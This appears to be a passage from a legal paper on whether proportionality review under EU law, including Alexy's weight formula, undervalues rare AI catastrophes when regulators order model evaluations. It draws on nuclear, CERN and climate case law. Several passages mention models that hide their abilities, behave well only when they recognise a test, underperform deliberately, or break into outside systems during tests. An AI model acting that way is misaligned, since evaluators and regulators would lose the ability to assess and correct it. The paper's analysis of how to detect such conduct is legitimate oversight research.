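In Alexy's weight formula, a serious harm counts as 4, and evidence that is merely not evidently false multiplies this by 1/4, for a score of 1. A moderate intrusion, such as several weeks of access to an unreleased model, scores 2, so the provider wins. The result is the same whether the regulator fears a thousand deaths or a billion, because the scale has no grade above serious.

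The formula's three grades undervalue catastrophes when the order is intrusive, but they can overvalue very improbable ones when the intrusion is light. Reliability cannot fall below 1/4 unless the assumption is evidently false, so a one-in-a-billion scenario and a one-in-fifty scenario may get the same score. Against a light intrusion (1), either scenario produces a tie, and the order stands.

Alexy also allows a finer scale, which divides each grade into three. The resulting nine grades run from very trivial (1) to very serious (256), and each is worth twice the one below. A catastrophe in the top grade, backed by evidence that is merely not evidently false, then scores 256 × 1/4 = 64. This outweighs an order in the middle of the moderate range (16) and ties with one at the lower end of the serious range (64). But as *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* points out, reliability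 can also have nine grades, which run down to 1/256. On that scale the worst harm with the weakest evidence scores 1 again, and any intrusion above the lowest grade outweighs it.

Alexy stops at nine grades because judges must be able to justify each one, and nobody would understand a category such as "seriously slightly moderate". He gives life imprisonment as an example of a very serious interference, and he thinks the "cripple" insult in the *Titanic* case may be an extraordinarily serious one. If harm to one person can reach the top grade, the scale cannot grade a pandemic as more serious.

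A regulator can gain a little by adding up different interests. An extended version of the formula sums the weights of principles on the same side, so life and public security, each serious and with a reliability of 1/4, would together score 2 and tie with the moderate order. However, the sum counts only interests that differ in kind, so a second million deaths adds nothing. The provider can also add interests of its own, such as confidentiality.

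A later refinement of the test can further reduce the weight given to unprecedented harms. *Principios formales* (Alexy 2014) splits reliability into two factors, one for the facts and one for the value judgements. Each can fall to 1/4, so their product can fall to 1/16, and Alexy accepts that this almost completely destroys the force of even the strongest reasons for restricting a right. A regulator might, for example, want to count the people who would never be born if humanity died out. The facts are uncertain, and so is the claim that a constitution protects these people. If both factors fell to 1/4, the harm would score 4 × 1/16 = 1/4 and be outweighed by the lightest intrusion.

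The ceiling is a defect of the formula, but it matters less in court because EU judges do not calculate and can describe a harm as grave as they think it is.

### The demand for certainty

Read literally, Alexy's second law of balancing requires more certainty for larger intrusions, regardless of the size of the harm. Under Alexy's weight formula, a more serious harm can make up for weaker evidence, but only until the harm reaches the top grade. *From constitutional discretion to the positivist weight formula* argues that the formula does not properly express Alexy's laws and proposes a different one.

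This law makes sense for a ban or a prison sentence, but it works badly for model evaluations, because the most intrusive evaluations are often the ones that would supply the missing evidence. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, evaluators may need to examine its internal signals or unreleased versions. An intrusion this serious requires evidence that counts as reliable on the three-grade scale, but a regulator can hardly have such evidence of hidden behaviour before anyone has looked for it.

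The regulator can partly avoid this problem by defending the order as a way to gain knowledge. The assumption that the test will show whether the model hides its abilities may be reliable, even if it is only a guess that the model does hide them. But the benefit the regulator can claim is then also smaller, as with any purely informational aim.

### Risks that nobody has demonstrated

Under *Pfizer*, EU authorities may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk. Such a risk gets no weight, however terrible the outcome would be. The chance of something that has never happened is hard to estimate. Gasiola and colleagues explain that a frequentist, who derives probabilities from observed cases, may put the chance at zero, whereas a Bayesian starts from a prior estimate and gets a figure above zero.

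Suppose companies have released 20 comparable models and none has caused a disaster. The observed frequency is zero. Yet even if each model had a 14% chance of causing one, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 20 did. The clean record therefore does not show whether the risk is negligible or large. Gasiola and colleagues add that a company using the frequentist method has a reason to collect less data, because harms it has not observed count as zero.

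The legal standard is lower than the frequentist one, so it should not stop evaluations of cyber or biological capabilities. It is a bigger obstacle to open-ended testing, which looks for dangers nobody has thought of, because the Commission cannot produce evidence of a risk it cannot name. Article 55 avoids this problem by requiring tests for the whole class of models, so the objection is strong only against an individual order to search for unknown abilities.

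### Costs with a claimant, benefits without one

A provider can prove the burden of an evaluation order by showing the court invoices, a delayed launch date and a list of engineers it had to reassign. The people the order might save do not know that they would benefit, and some are not yet born. Most precautionary measures are therefore at the same disadvantage as the German cannabis ban in Alexy's analysis, because the court must weigh a known burden against a predicted benefit.

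In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues that officials may delay precautions without good reason when they cost money now and the benefits lie in the distant future. He also argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses.

The bias is smaller in court than it looks. The Commission represents the public, and a company's evidence of its costs often fails, as Amazon's did. Some of the people absent from court would also lose from the order, such as patients waiting for a medicine that the delayed model would have helped to design.

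A provider can challenge an order that demands too much testing, but a citizen who thinks the AI Office demands too little has hardly any way to bring a case. German constitutional theory prohibits excessive measures and, where the state must protect someone, insufficient ones too. But the state may choose among the measures that would protect people adequately, as *Limited Review* explains, so this duty would rarely force a regulator to order a particular test.

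### One evaluation at a time

Mougan and colleagues carry out the balancing step for each evaluation separately. This can work if a regulator counts the full expected benefit of every order, because the separate assessments then add up to the value of the whole programme. They don't add up if someone rounds small chances down to zero, or if the tests are worth more together than separately.

Suppose that one of 200 models is dangerous and nobody knows which, so each has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. A court that dismissed chances below 1% as too remote would annul the evaluation orders for all 200, although one of the models is certainly dangerous.

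Repeated runs of the same test can be informative together even if each adds little. If a model fails one attempt at an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 95%, but after 59 failures in a row the rate is probably below 5%. Assessed alone, each additional run seems to reveal almost nothing, and a provider could object to any of them on that ground. Testing many models also has benefits that can't be attributed to any single order to test a model. A company that expects a test of every model may add safeguards before the evaluators arrive, and scores become easier to interpret once several models have taken the same test.

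A challenge to Article 55 itself would not have this problem, because the court would consider the whole class of models. The objection therefore applies to individual orders, and it is strong when the Commission defends each order in isolation.

### How far the test already compensates

Light review protects the regulator from many of these errors. *Limited Review* distinguishes three verdicts on a decision: fully correct, not fully correct but not evidently wrong, and evidently wrong. Under the lightest review, courts strike down only evidently wrong decisions, and a tie also favours the state. A judge who gave a catastrophe too little weight would therefore seldom strike down a law because of it. Alexy bases this deference on democracy, which requires an elected legislature to make as many of society's important decisions as possible. The AI Office is not elected, so it can claim less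 deference on this ground.

Judicial deference helps only a regulator that wants to act. The AI Office must also apply the proportionality principle itself when it decides which evaluations to require, and Mougan and colleagues wrote their method for regulators. An official who used a capped scale might never propose ordering an evaluation, and no court would find out. The proportionality test probably hinders the prevention of catastrophes more by discouraging officials in this way than through court rulings.

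The precautionary principle lowers the amount of evidence a regulator needs, but it does not raise the maximum severity the test can assign to a harm. It therefore helps more with the objections about certainty and hypothetical risks than with the objection about scale.

The strongest reply is that evaluations cost little compared with the losses they could help prevent. In the earlier example, an evaluation with an expected cost of €7 million, including false alarms, was worthwhile if the chance of a €100 billion loss exceeded 1 in 4,300. For a €10 trillion loss, that threshold falls to about 1 in 430,000. An automated evaluation through an API costs much less and would be proportionate under almost any method of weighing.

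The replies are weakest when an order is highly intrusive, is based on little evidence and concerns an unprecedented harm. Few orders have all three features, but those that do include orders for some of the deep-access tests that would best reveal whether a model is hiding its abilities.

### Other ways to weigh a rare catastrophe

#### Expected value

Multiplying probability by loss puts no cap on how much a loss can count, so a loss of €10 trillion counts a hundred times as much as an equally likely loss of €100 billion. But it also treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing €10 trillion as equal to a certain loss of €10 million, and few societies would agree.

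Gasiola and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator first set a threshold for severity, then estimate the probability only of harms above it. A regulator that began with probability might dismiss an AI-assisted biological attack at once, because nobody can measure how likely it is. Gasiola and colleagues find the severity-first approach in the AI Act itself, which bans the police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely the harm is in a particular case.

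#### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman developed the best-known argument that standard cost-benefit analysis underrates catastrophes. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calculated how much consumption people should give up today to secure one more unit in the future. His answer depends on this average:

**E[M] = β · E[exp(−ηY)]**

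*Y* is the logarithmic growth of consumption after all damage, *η* measures how much people dislike risk, and *β* reflects their preference for the present. An extra unit of consumption is worth most to people who have little, so the worst futures dominate the average.

If *Y* follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the result is finite. In reality, people have to estimate the spread from limited data. Including that uncertainty in the calculation turns the bell curve into a distribution with "fat tails", in which extreme outcomes are much more likely. With very little data (three degrees of freedom), an outcome six units below the average has a chance of roughly 1 in 200, compared with about 1 in a billion on a bell curve with the same unit.

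In a fat tail, the probability of a collapse in consumption shrinks only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially. The value rises faster than the probability falls, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. Taken literally, this means people should sacrifice almost everything now to insure against the worst. No finite amount of data removes the infinity.

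To get a usable number, Weitzman capped the possible loss with a figure similar to the value governments place on saving a life, but applied to the end of civilisation or the natural world. Any cost-benefit analysis then depends heavily on that figure, which he could only say was presumably very big.

He concluded that, other things being equal, a risk-averse society should take a tiny probability of disaster more seriously the more speculative that probability is, which is nearly the reverse of Alexy's second law. As an illustration, he combined 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide with an estimate of further natural emissions. He derived a chance of about 5% that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C, and about 1% that it would warm by more than 20°C. He called these figures wildly uncertain and argued that the uncertainty strengthened the case for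 action, whereas a provider's lawyer would use uncertainty of this kind to attack the order.

Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Weitzman had answered an earlier critique from Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the particular mathematics.

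A short record provides little evidence about extremes, and this applies well to AI. But the theorem supports safeguards more directly than it supports testing. If no finite amount of data can make the worst case negligible, a clean test result should not be very reassuring, and a test is valuable mainly when a bad result would lead someone to limit the damage.

#### Sunstein and Posner

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached a similar conclusion without relying on infinity. Under his catastrophic harm precautionary principle, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophic outcome is possible. He relies partly on the difference between risk, where people can assign probabilities, and uncertainty, where they cannot. If the AI Office cannot estimate the chance that a model will escape human control, it faces uncertainty, and the lack of an estimate is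 a poor reason to do nothing.

Sunstein (2006) also argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that when regulators do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. An evaluation is close to such an option, because a modest cost now lets the regulator act in time if the danger is real. It is worth less after a provider has published its model's weights, because the provider cannot recall them. The case for testing before release is therefore much stronger for open models.

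Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, defined a catastrophe in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* as an event of very low believed probability whose harm would seem "discontinuous with the flow of events that preceded it". Weitzman quotes this definition along with Posner's remark that the probability is often unknown, which frustrates attempts to respond rationally. Posner kept cost-benefit analysis but also used it in reverse, dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause to find the probability that the spending implies. If Europe spent €10 million a year on tests that could remove the whole risk of a €10 trillion loss, the spending would make sense if the annual chance of that loss were at least one in a million.

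Posner's method is the most useful of these for a court, because the provider can see and dispute the regulator's assumptions. But it still needs a figure for the loss, and a large enough figure can justify almost any measure.

### When tiny probabilities justify everything

Suppose a regulator values each of the world's 8 billion lives at €3 million, so that human extinction would cost €24 quadrillion. If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, the expected loss is €24 million. An evaluation that removed 30% of that risk would be worth €7.2 million, slightly more than the €7 million cost in the earlier example. If the chance were one in a million, the regulator could impose costs of up to €7.2 billion for the same evaluation. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, so whether the order may cost millions or billions would depend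 on a guess. Counting future generations would raise both sums enormously.

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if even a tiny chance of a large enough outcome overrides any certain loss. Under such a rule, anyone could override the rights of a provider, or of anyone else, by describing a terrible enough disaster. The regulator would have a strong incentive to describe one, and a court could not check the claim. Weitzman's theorem in its unbounded form is an extreme case, because an infinite expected loss outweighs every finite burden.

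A fanatical rule does not even give the regulator a usable answer. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) calls strong versions of the precautionary principle "literally paralyzing", because action and inaction both create risks. The evaluation might lead to the catastrophe if thieves stole the weights from an evaluator, or if the delay held back a model that would have defended hospitals against attack. These chances are also tiny, and the possible harm is just as vast. Sunstein still thinks it sensible to spend money against a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do against terrorism, but he objects to considering the worst case on only one side.

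Alexy's ceiling on the weight of a harm keeps imagined harms from growing without limit and overriding every right. The Charter's protection of the essence of a right does something similar. But the ceiling suits evaluation orders badly, because they are usually mild compared with the measures that make fanaticism about small risks frightening. One can accept a small chance of disaster as a reason for a month of testing without accepting it as a reason for closing a company.

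### Possible corrections and what they cost

#### Open-ended severity scales

A regulator could keep Alexy's grades and add another for every tenfold rise in deaths, doubling the score each time. If a thousand deaths score 4, a million score 32 and a billion score 256. The table shows the result when the evidence is merely not evidently false. The provider wins if the result is above 1.

| Deaths feared | Moderate order, three grades | Moderate order, open scale | Order to hand over weights, open scale |
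|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 (tie) | 2 |
| 1 million | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 billion | 2 | 1/32 | 1/16 |

The open scale distinguishes a large accident from a global disaster, but it lets any scenario with a million deaths justify handing over the weights unless the scenario is evidently false. To prevent this, the regulator would also have to extend the reliability scale downwards, for example by halving the score for every tenfold fall in the estimated probability. The formula would then rank dangers by expected deaths, so the regulator would need the probabilities that Alexy's coarse grades were designed to make unnecessary. Finer scales also produce fewer ties, and ties currently favour the state.

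#### Probability thresholds

Ignoring harms below a minimum probability would stop fanaticism directly. *Limited Review* mentions all-or-nothing reliability thresholds as a possibility in other fields, such as criminal law, but finds a sliding scale plausible for weighing individual rights against public goods.

A threshold creates a sharp cutoff that both sides will try to exploit. A provider could define the event narrowly, as harm from one model in one month, and a regulator could define it broadly, as harm from any model in a decade. Small risks also add up. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000 per model and companies release 200 models a year that fall just below it, society accepts about a 2% chance of catastrophe each year. A threshold should therefore apply to all models together over a fixed period, although the Commission would then have to divide the permitted risk among competing companies.

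The authority should state whatever threshold it uses. *Epistemic constitutionalism* (2025) argues that courts should make clear which burden and standard of proof they apply when they reason from principles. This would take little effort, and it would show whether a court rejected an order because the evidence was weak or because the court demanded near certainty.

#### Review of whole programmes

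A court could assess a year's evaluations by what they reveal in combination. This would correct the rounding error in the example of 200 models. But it would disadvantage the provider, which could lose its best argument, that this particular test of its model is useless. Fundamental rights belong to individual companies and people, so a court should hesitate to uphold a pointless order just because other orders were useful.

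As a compromise, the Commission could rely on benefits to the programme only if it had described them in advance, in a published plan that stated which models it would test and how it would use the results. Each order would still have to contribute something to the plan. Because providers could train their models for the tests announced in the plan, the Commission would have to keep the content of the tests secret.

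#### Testing until confidence is adequate

The most natural way to correct for undervaluing rare catastrophes is the one Mougan and colleagues already build into their tiers, because it makes thin evidence a reason to investigate further.

Testing for rare behaviours has no obvious end. Each attempt in *AutoformBench* cost $41. At that price, the 3,000 or so attempts needed to rule out a one-in-1,000 behaviour with 95% confidence would cost about $123,000, and the 3 million or so needed for a one-in-a-million behaviour would cost about $123 million. Providers would be paying to reduce the regulator's uncertainty, and those whose models are hardest to understand would pay most.

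The regulator therefore needs a rule for when to stop testing. It could stop when no plausible result would change its decision, or when another round of tests would cost more than safeguards that work whether or not the model is dangerous. In the second case, it should ask for the safeguards even if it doesn't know how dangerous the model is. Article 93 allows that request only if the evaluation has raised serious concern, so the regulator sometimes needs adequate confidence in the danger for legal as well as scientific reasons.

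## How courts have treated small chances of catastrophe

Courts have ruled in several cases on possible disasters that were unlikely or whose probability nobody could estimate. Most of these cases concern nuclear power, and one concerns a particle accelerator. In nearly all of them, citizens wanted the state to do more, whereas an AI provider challenging an evaluation order wants it to do less.

### The Kalkar reactor and residual risk

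In December 1972 German authorities issued the first partial permit for a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more plutonium than it consumes, at Kalkar near the Dutch border. A man who owned a farm within a mile of the site sued. The appeal court thought parliament should have laid down more concrete rules for such a dangerous technology, and referred the Atomic Energy Act to the Federal Constitutional Court. The appeal court was concerned about how severe the consequences of producing and recycling plutonium might be, and nobody gave the judges a probability for them.

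Germany's Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution that science and technology at the time showed to be necessary. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld this rule and read it as a sliding scale, on which the acceptable probability of an accident falls as the possible harm becomes more serious. The judges gave no numbers and set no highest grade of harm, so their scale has no ceiling like the one in Alexy's formula.

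The scale does not fall to zero, however. An authority may license a reactor even though nobody can rule out an accident with absolute certainty. The court called the remaining risk the residual risk. It comes from the limits of human knowledge, and all citizens have to bear it, because a state that tolerated no such risk could permit hardly any technology. Once scientists can describe a danger and engineers can prevent it, the danger no longer counts as residual. Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, therefore stresses that the court expects the state to keep revising its assessment of risk.

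The court also compared three legal standards for safety. "Generally recognised technical rules" are easy to establish but lag behind new technology. The "state of the art", which Article 55 of the AI Act uses, is more demanding because it can include methods that are not yet generally recognised. "Existing scientific knowledge" is the most demanding. The judges thought such open wording protected people better than fixed rules, which would soon be out of date. The same reasoning supports the legislature's choice not to name any tests in Article 55.

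After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the German parliament ordered every remaining nuclear plant to close by the end of 2022. According to Kersten, the government's ethics commission had found that Fukushima changed how people perceived the risk, not the risk itself. Energy companies challenged the law as a violation of their property rights. They won compensation on some points but lost on the main one in the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016). A legislature that may make citizens bear a residual risk may therefore also choose to remove it at a company's expense. A duty to evaluate AI models for dangerous capabilities burdens a company far less than closing its plants.

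### The claim that a collider could destroy the Earth

A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 km from the CERN physics laboratory near Geneva, went to court in Germany because she feared that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. She argued that, in the worst case, the planet had less than five years left. She wanted Germany, one of CERN's 20 member states, to press for a limit on the collider's energy until somebody had disproved the danger by experiment.

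Most physicists ruled out the danger for several independent reasons. The collider might not produce black holes at all. If it did, they should evaporate at once. Even if they were stable, cosmic rays had caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without harm since long before laboratories existed. Some very dense stars would also not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them.

A three-judge panel of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) declined to take the case but set a demanding standard for the state. Scientists must be able to "practically" exclude the possibility that a research project will cause an event of apocalyptic scale. If scientists seriously discuss such an event, or cannot fully exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions, and if the state itself takes part in the activity, it must stop. The authorities must also exhaust the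 available sources of knowledge and have experts analyse the risk.

The woman lost because she had not shown that there was a danger to which these duties applied. The panel objected to three features of her warning:

- It relied on ideas that nobody had published or worked out, and that conflicted with established physics.
- It did not engage with the evidence against it. Even the few scientists who shared her concern claimed only that nobody had refuted their models.
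- Nobody could test it independently, because the only evidence for the danger was the disaster she predicted.

She could not make up for these gaps by pointing to the size of the harm. The panel reasoned that otherwise anyone could stop any research project by inventing a suitable catastrophe. The court answers the problem of fanaticism by refusing to weigh a disaster until somebody has given a coherent account of how it might happen. It does not limit how much weight the disaster can then have.

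The panel also explained why Kalkar was different. Everyone agreed that the reactor would hold deadly radioactive material, and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it.

Critics of the collider failed elsewhere too. The European Court of Human Rights refused to block its launch in 2008 (Swissinfo, *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*). In the United States, an appeal failed because the plaintiff had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and because the United States did not control the machine (Calamia, 2010, *Judge*).

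### "Remote and speculative" nuclear accidents

American courts have dealt with small chances of disaster mainly under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major decision before making it, but leaves the decision to them. Like a duty to evaluate AI models, it produces information. Agencies need not study effects that are "remote and speculative", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has relied on that exception several times.

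#### Limerick, 1989

The Limerick nuclear plant stands near Philadelphia, and the NRC expected about seven million people to live within 50 miles of it by 2000. A local group, Limerick Ecology Action, complained that the NRC had not considered design changes that would limit the damage from a severe accident. The NRC had excluded such changes from individual licensing cases through a general policy statement. In court, its lawyers also argued that severe accidents were remote and speculative.

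The Third Circuit (1989), the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, rejected this. The NRC had made no such finding when it decided the case, and its conduct suggested otherwise. It had spent $50 million studying severe accidents and required evacuation plans for them. A dissenting commissioner had cited the NRC's estimate that the chance of an accident at least as bad as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 was "50-50" over the next 20 years.

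That estimate covered the whole industry. If there were 100 reactors, it implies a chance of about 1 in 2,900 per reactor per year, which sounds remote. The Third Circuit did not do this calculation, but it reasoned that risk is likelihood times consequences, so the same accident is a greater risk near a large city. It sent the case back for the NRC to consider the design changes.

The group lost its argument about sabotage. The NRC's staff had concluded that nobody could yet estimate the probability of sabotage. An expert for the group replied that insiders had committed at least eleven acts of sabotage between 1971 and 1981. The majority held that this was not enough, because the group had offered no method for using such incidents to assess the risk.

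#### San Luis Obispo, 2006

Seventeen years later the Ninth Circuit took a different view of unquantified risks. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v NRC*, a local group challenged the NRC's refusal to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on a utility's proposed store for spent fuel at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The group gave no probability for an attack, but argued that the store would be a target and would make an attack on the plant more likely.

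The NRC gave four reasons for refusing to study the effects of a terrorist attack. It said that an attack was too remote from its licensing decision, that nobody could quantify the risk, that NEPA does not require agencies to study the worst case, and that a public procedure was unsuitable for handling security secrets. The court rejected all four. It found that the NRC could not reasonably call terrorism speculative while carrying out a "top to bottom" review of security against it. The NRC also did not need a probability to study how attackers might strike, where the site was vulnerable and how much radiation might escape. Secrecy might justify changing the procedure, but it did not excuse the NRC from doing the analysis.

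The group won a supplementary assessment from the NRC but little else. It challenged the assessment for being inadequate and for relying on information the group could not see, but the Ninth Circuit ruled for the NRC in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011).

American judges disagree about whether a NEPA study must cover terrorism. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) criticises the Third Circuit's ruling that relicensing the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey would not "cause" the effects of an attack from the air. An AI developer could similarly argue that releasing a model does not cause the harm when a criminal decides to misuse it. That argument would not work against the AI Act, because its definition of systemic risk is wide enough to include misuse. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies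 on what a NEPA study must cover, so the 2006 case might end differently today.

The NRC once declined to discuss the risk of severe accidents but now estimates it. In 1996 it made a deliberately high estimate of that risk and still called it "small". Its 2024 update added dangers that the first study had not quantified, such as earthquakes, yet the new figures were on average about 120 times lower, according to the D.C. Circuit (2026). Further study can lower the estimated risk of a rare disaster, which is one reason an AI provider confident in its model might welcome an evaluation.

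### When the state does too little

These lawsuits rest on the reverse of proportionality, which stops the state from restricting someone too much. A state that also has a duty to protect people can break the law by restricting a dangerous activity too little.

In a 1975 abortion case, German judges ruled that the right to life gives the state a duty to protect life. In a second abortion case in 1993, they named the lower limit on that protection the *Untermaßverbot*, or bar on insufficient protection. The state has wide discretion between this limit and the upper one, which bars excessive measures. Banning all new AI models would probably be excessive, and doing nothing about models that help people build weapons would probably be insufficient.

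It is hard to prove that a state has fallen below the lower limit. According to the CERN decision, the state violates its duty only if it has taken no protective measures at all, or if its measures are wholly unsuitable, completely inadequate or fall well short of the aim. One of the few successful challenges was decided in December 2021. People with disabilities had brought it because they feared that doctors would pass them over if intensive care beds ran out in the pandemic. Parliament had passed no rules on the question, and the court ordered it to do so without delay but left the content largely to parliament.

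The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar duty to dangerous activities. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of such an explosion two years earlier. The court found a violation of the right to life and held that states must regulate dangerous activities, including how operators run and supervise them.

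#### The climate rulings

The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) considered a law that required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. The complainants, many of them young, argued that this was too little. The court rejected their claim under the duty to protect, because the law was not manifestly inadequate, but ruled in their favour on the protection of their future freedom. Government advisers had estimated that Germany could still emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards. The law would have let the country use up most of that by 2030, and people would then have had to accept drastic restrictions on almost everything they did. After the ruling, Parliament raised the target to 65%.

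In *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older women complained that heatwaves threatened their health. The European Court of Human Rights held by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated their right to private and family life. The country had missed its earlier emissions target and had not quantified how much it could still emit. The association only had to show that the missing measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that stricter rules would have prevented any particular illness.

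In a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. This includes assessing risks, following the science, taking precautions under uncertainty and regulating private companies. The opinion is not binding, but it is an authoritative account of binding law.

These rulings are relevant because they require states to investigate and regulate a danger created mostly by private activity. They offer little guidance on improbable disasters, because climate change is already happening and scientists largely agree about its causes.

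### What moved the courts, and whether it applies to AI

Claimants did best when they could explain how the harm would come about. The risk of cyberattacks using AI resembles the risk in Kalkar, because it is accepted that the strongest models can break into networks and the dispute is about whether safeguards can control them. For biological weapons, the mechanism is clear, but the evidence that models help novices in a laboratory is mixed. For loss of control, as in the CERN case, the feared event has never happened, but some of the steps towards it have. Models have broken into outside systems during tests, and other researchers can examine and repeat such tests.

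The argument that a model is hiding dangerous abilities would still fail under the CERN decision if its proponent treated every clean test as further proof of concealment, because no evidence could then refute it. A regulator can avoid this by stating in advance which result would reassure it, for example that evaluators with access to the model's internal signals find no trace of deliberate underperformance.

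Expert agreement mattered a lot in the CERN and climate cases, but it is the factor that transfers least well to AI. The International AI Safety Report plays a similar role to the UN's climate panel but reflects much less agreement, especially about loss of control. AI also has no equivalent of the cosmic rays, a natural experiment that has run for billions of years without a disaster. Physicists could give positive reasons why the collider was safe, whereas METR called the risk from Anthropic's models low mainly because of what the models could not yet do.

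When experts are divided, German judges leave the assessment to the government, which helps a regulator whether it orders evaluations or decides against them.

Judges were least forgiving of authorities that had not assessed the danger. The NRC lost in 1989 and 2006 over dangers it had excluded in advance. It won on sabotage, where its staff had at least explained why they could not estimate the risk, and again in 2011 after it had done the analysis. The German government won the CERN case partly because it had assessed the danger. Whether an authority has assessed the danger matters in almost the same way for AI. This also makes it awkward for a government that funds an institute to study AI risks, as the UK does, to call those risks speculative.

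### Could a state have to require AI evaluations?

The best argument for mandatory evaluations starts from the CERN decision, under which the state must make every effort to recognise dangers early where reasonable doubts exist. The models belong to private companies, so officials can look for the danger only if the companies give them access or the law requires it. If voluntary testing broke down, for instance because a leading developer refused all outside evaluators, mandatory evaluation might be the only way left to investigate.

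There are good replies to this argument. The passage comes from a panel decision that rejected the claim, so it carries less weight than a full judgment. A state may choose its means, and it could test models after release, buy access or require companies to report incidents. A court that found a breach would probably order the legislature to act but leave the method open, as the German judges did in 2021 over intensive care. The argument about future freedom would also be hard to apply to AI models, because it depended on a measurable carbon budget that was running out, and nobody knows how many models companies can still release safely.

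In the EU the question is less urgent because the AI Act already requires evaluations. A claimant would have to argue that the Commission does not enforce this requirement, and a German court could not order the Commission to do so. At most, the court could tell the German government to press for enforcement, much as the CERN complainant wanted the government to press for lower energies. The panel in that case left open whether the duty to protect extends that far. US law offers almost no basis for a similar duty. The Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution did not oblige a county to protect a boy from his violent father, even though social workers knew of the danger.

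| Court | Who could bring a claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| German Federal Constitutional Court | People whose own rights are at stake. In 2021 it heard complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal but turned away two environmental associations | Showing that existing protection is wholly inadequate |
| European Court of Human Rights | Individuals who are severely affected, and in climate cases also suitable associations | The rule for associations was made for climate change, and claimants must try national courts first |
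| EU courts | Member states and EU institutions, but individuals only if a measure singles them out | Almost nobody is singled out by a risk to everyone |
| International Court of Justice | States. Some UN bodies can ask for an opinion | The state being sued must accept the court's jurisdiction |

In March 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Carvalho* (C-565/19 P) that families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji could not sue for stricter EU emission targets. The *Plaumann* test requires applicants to be affected in a way that distinguishes them from everyone else, and the court found that climate change did not affect the families in that way. A risk of human extinction would distinguish people even less. Most of the strongest AI models come from the United States and China, and neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another state could sue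 them there only with their consent or under a treaty that provides for it.
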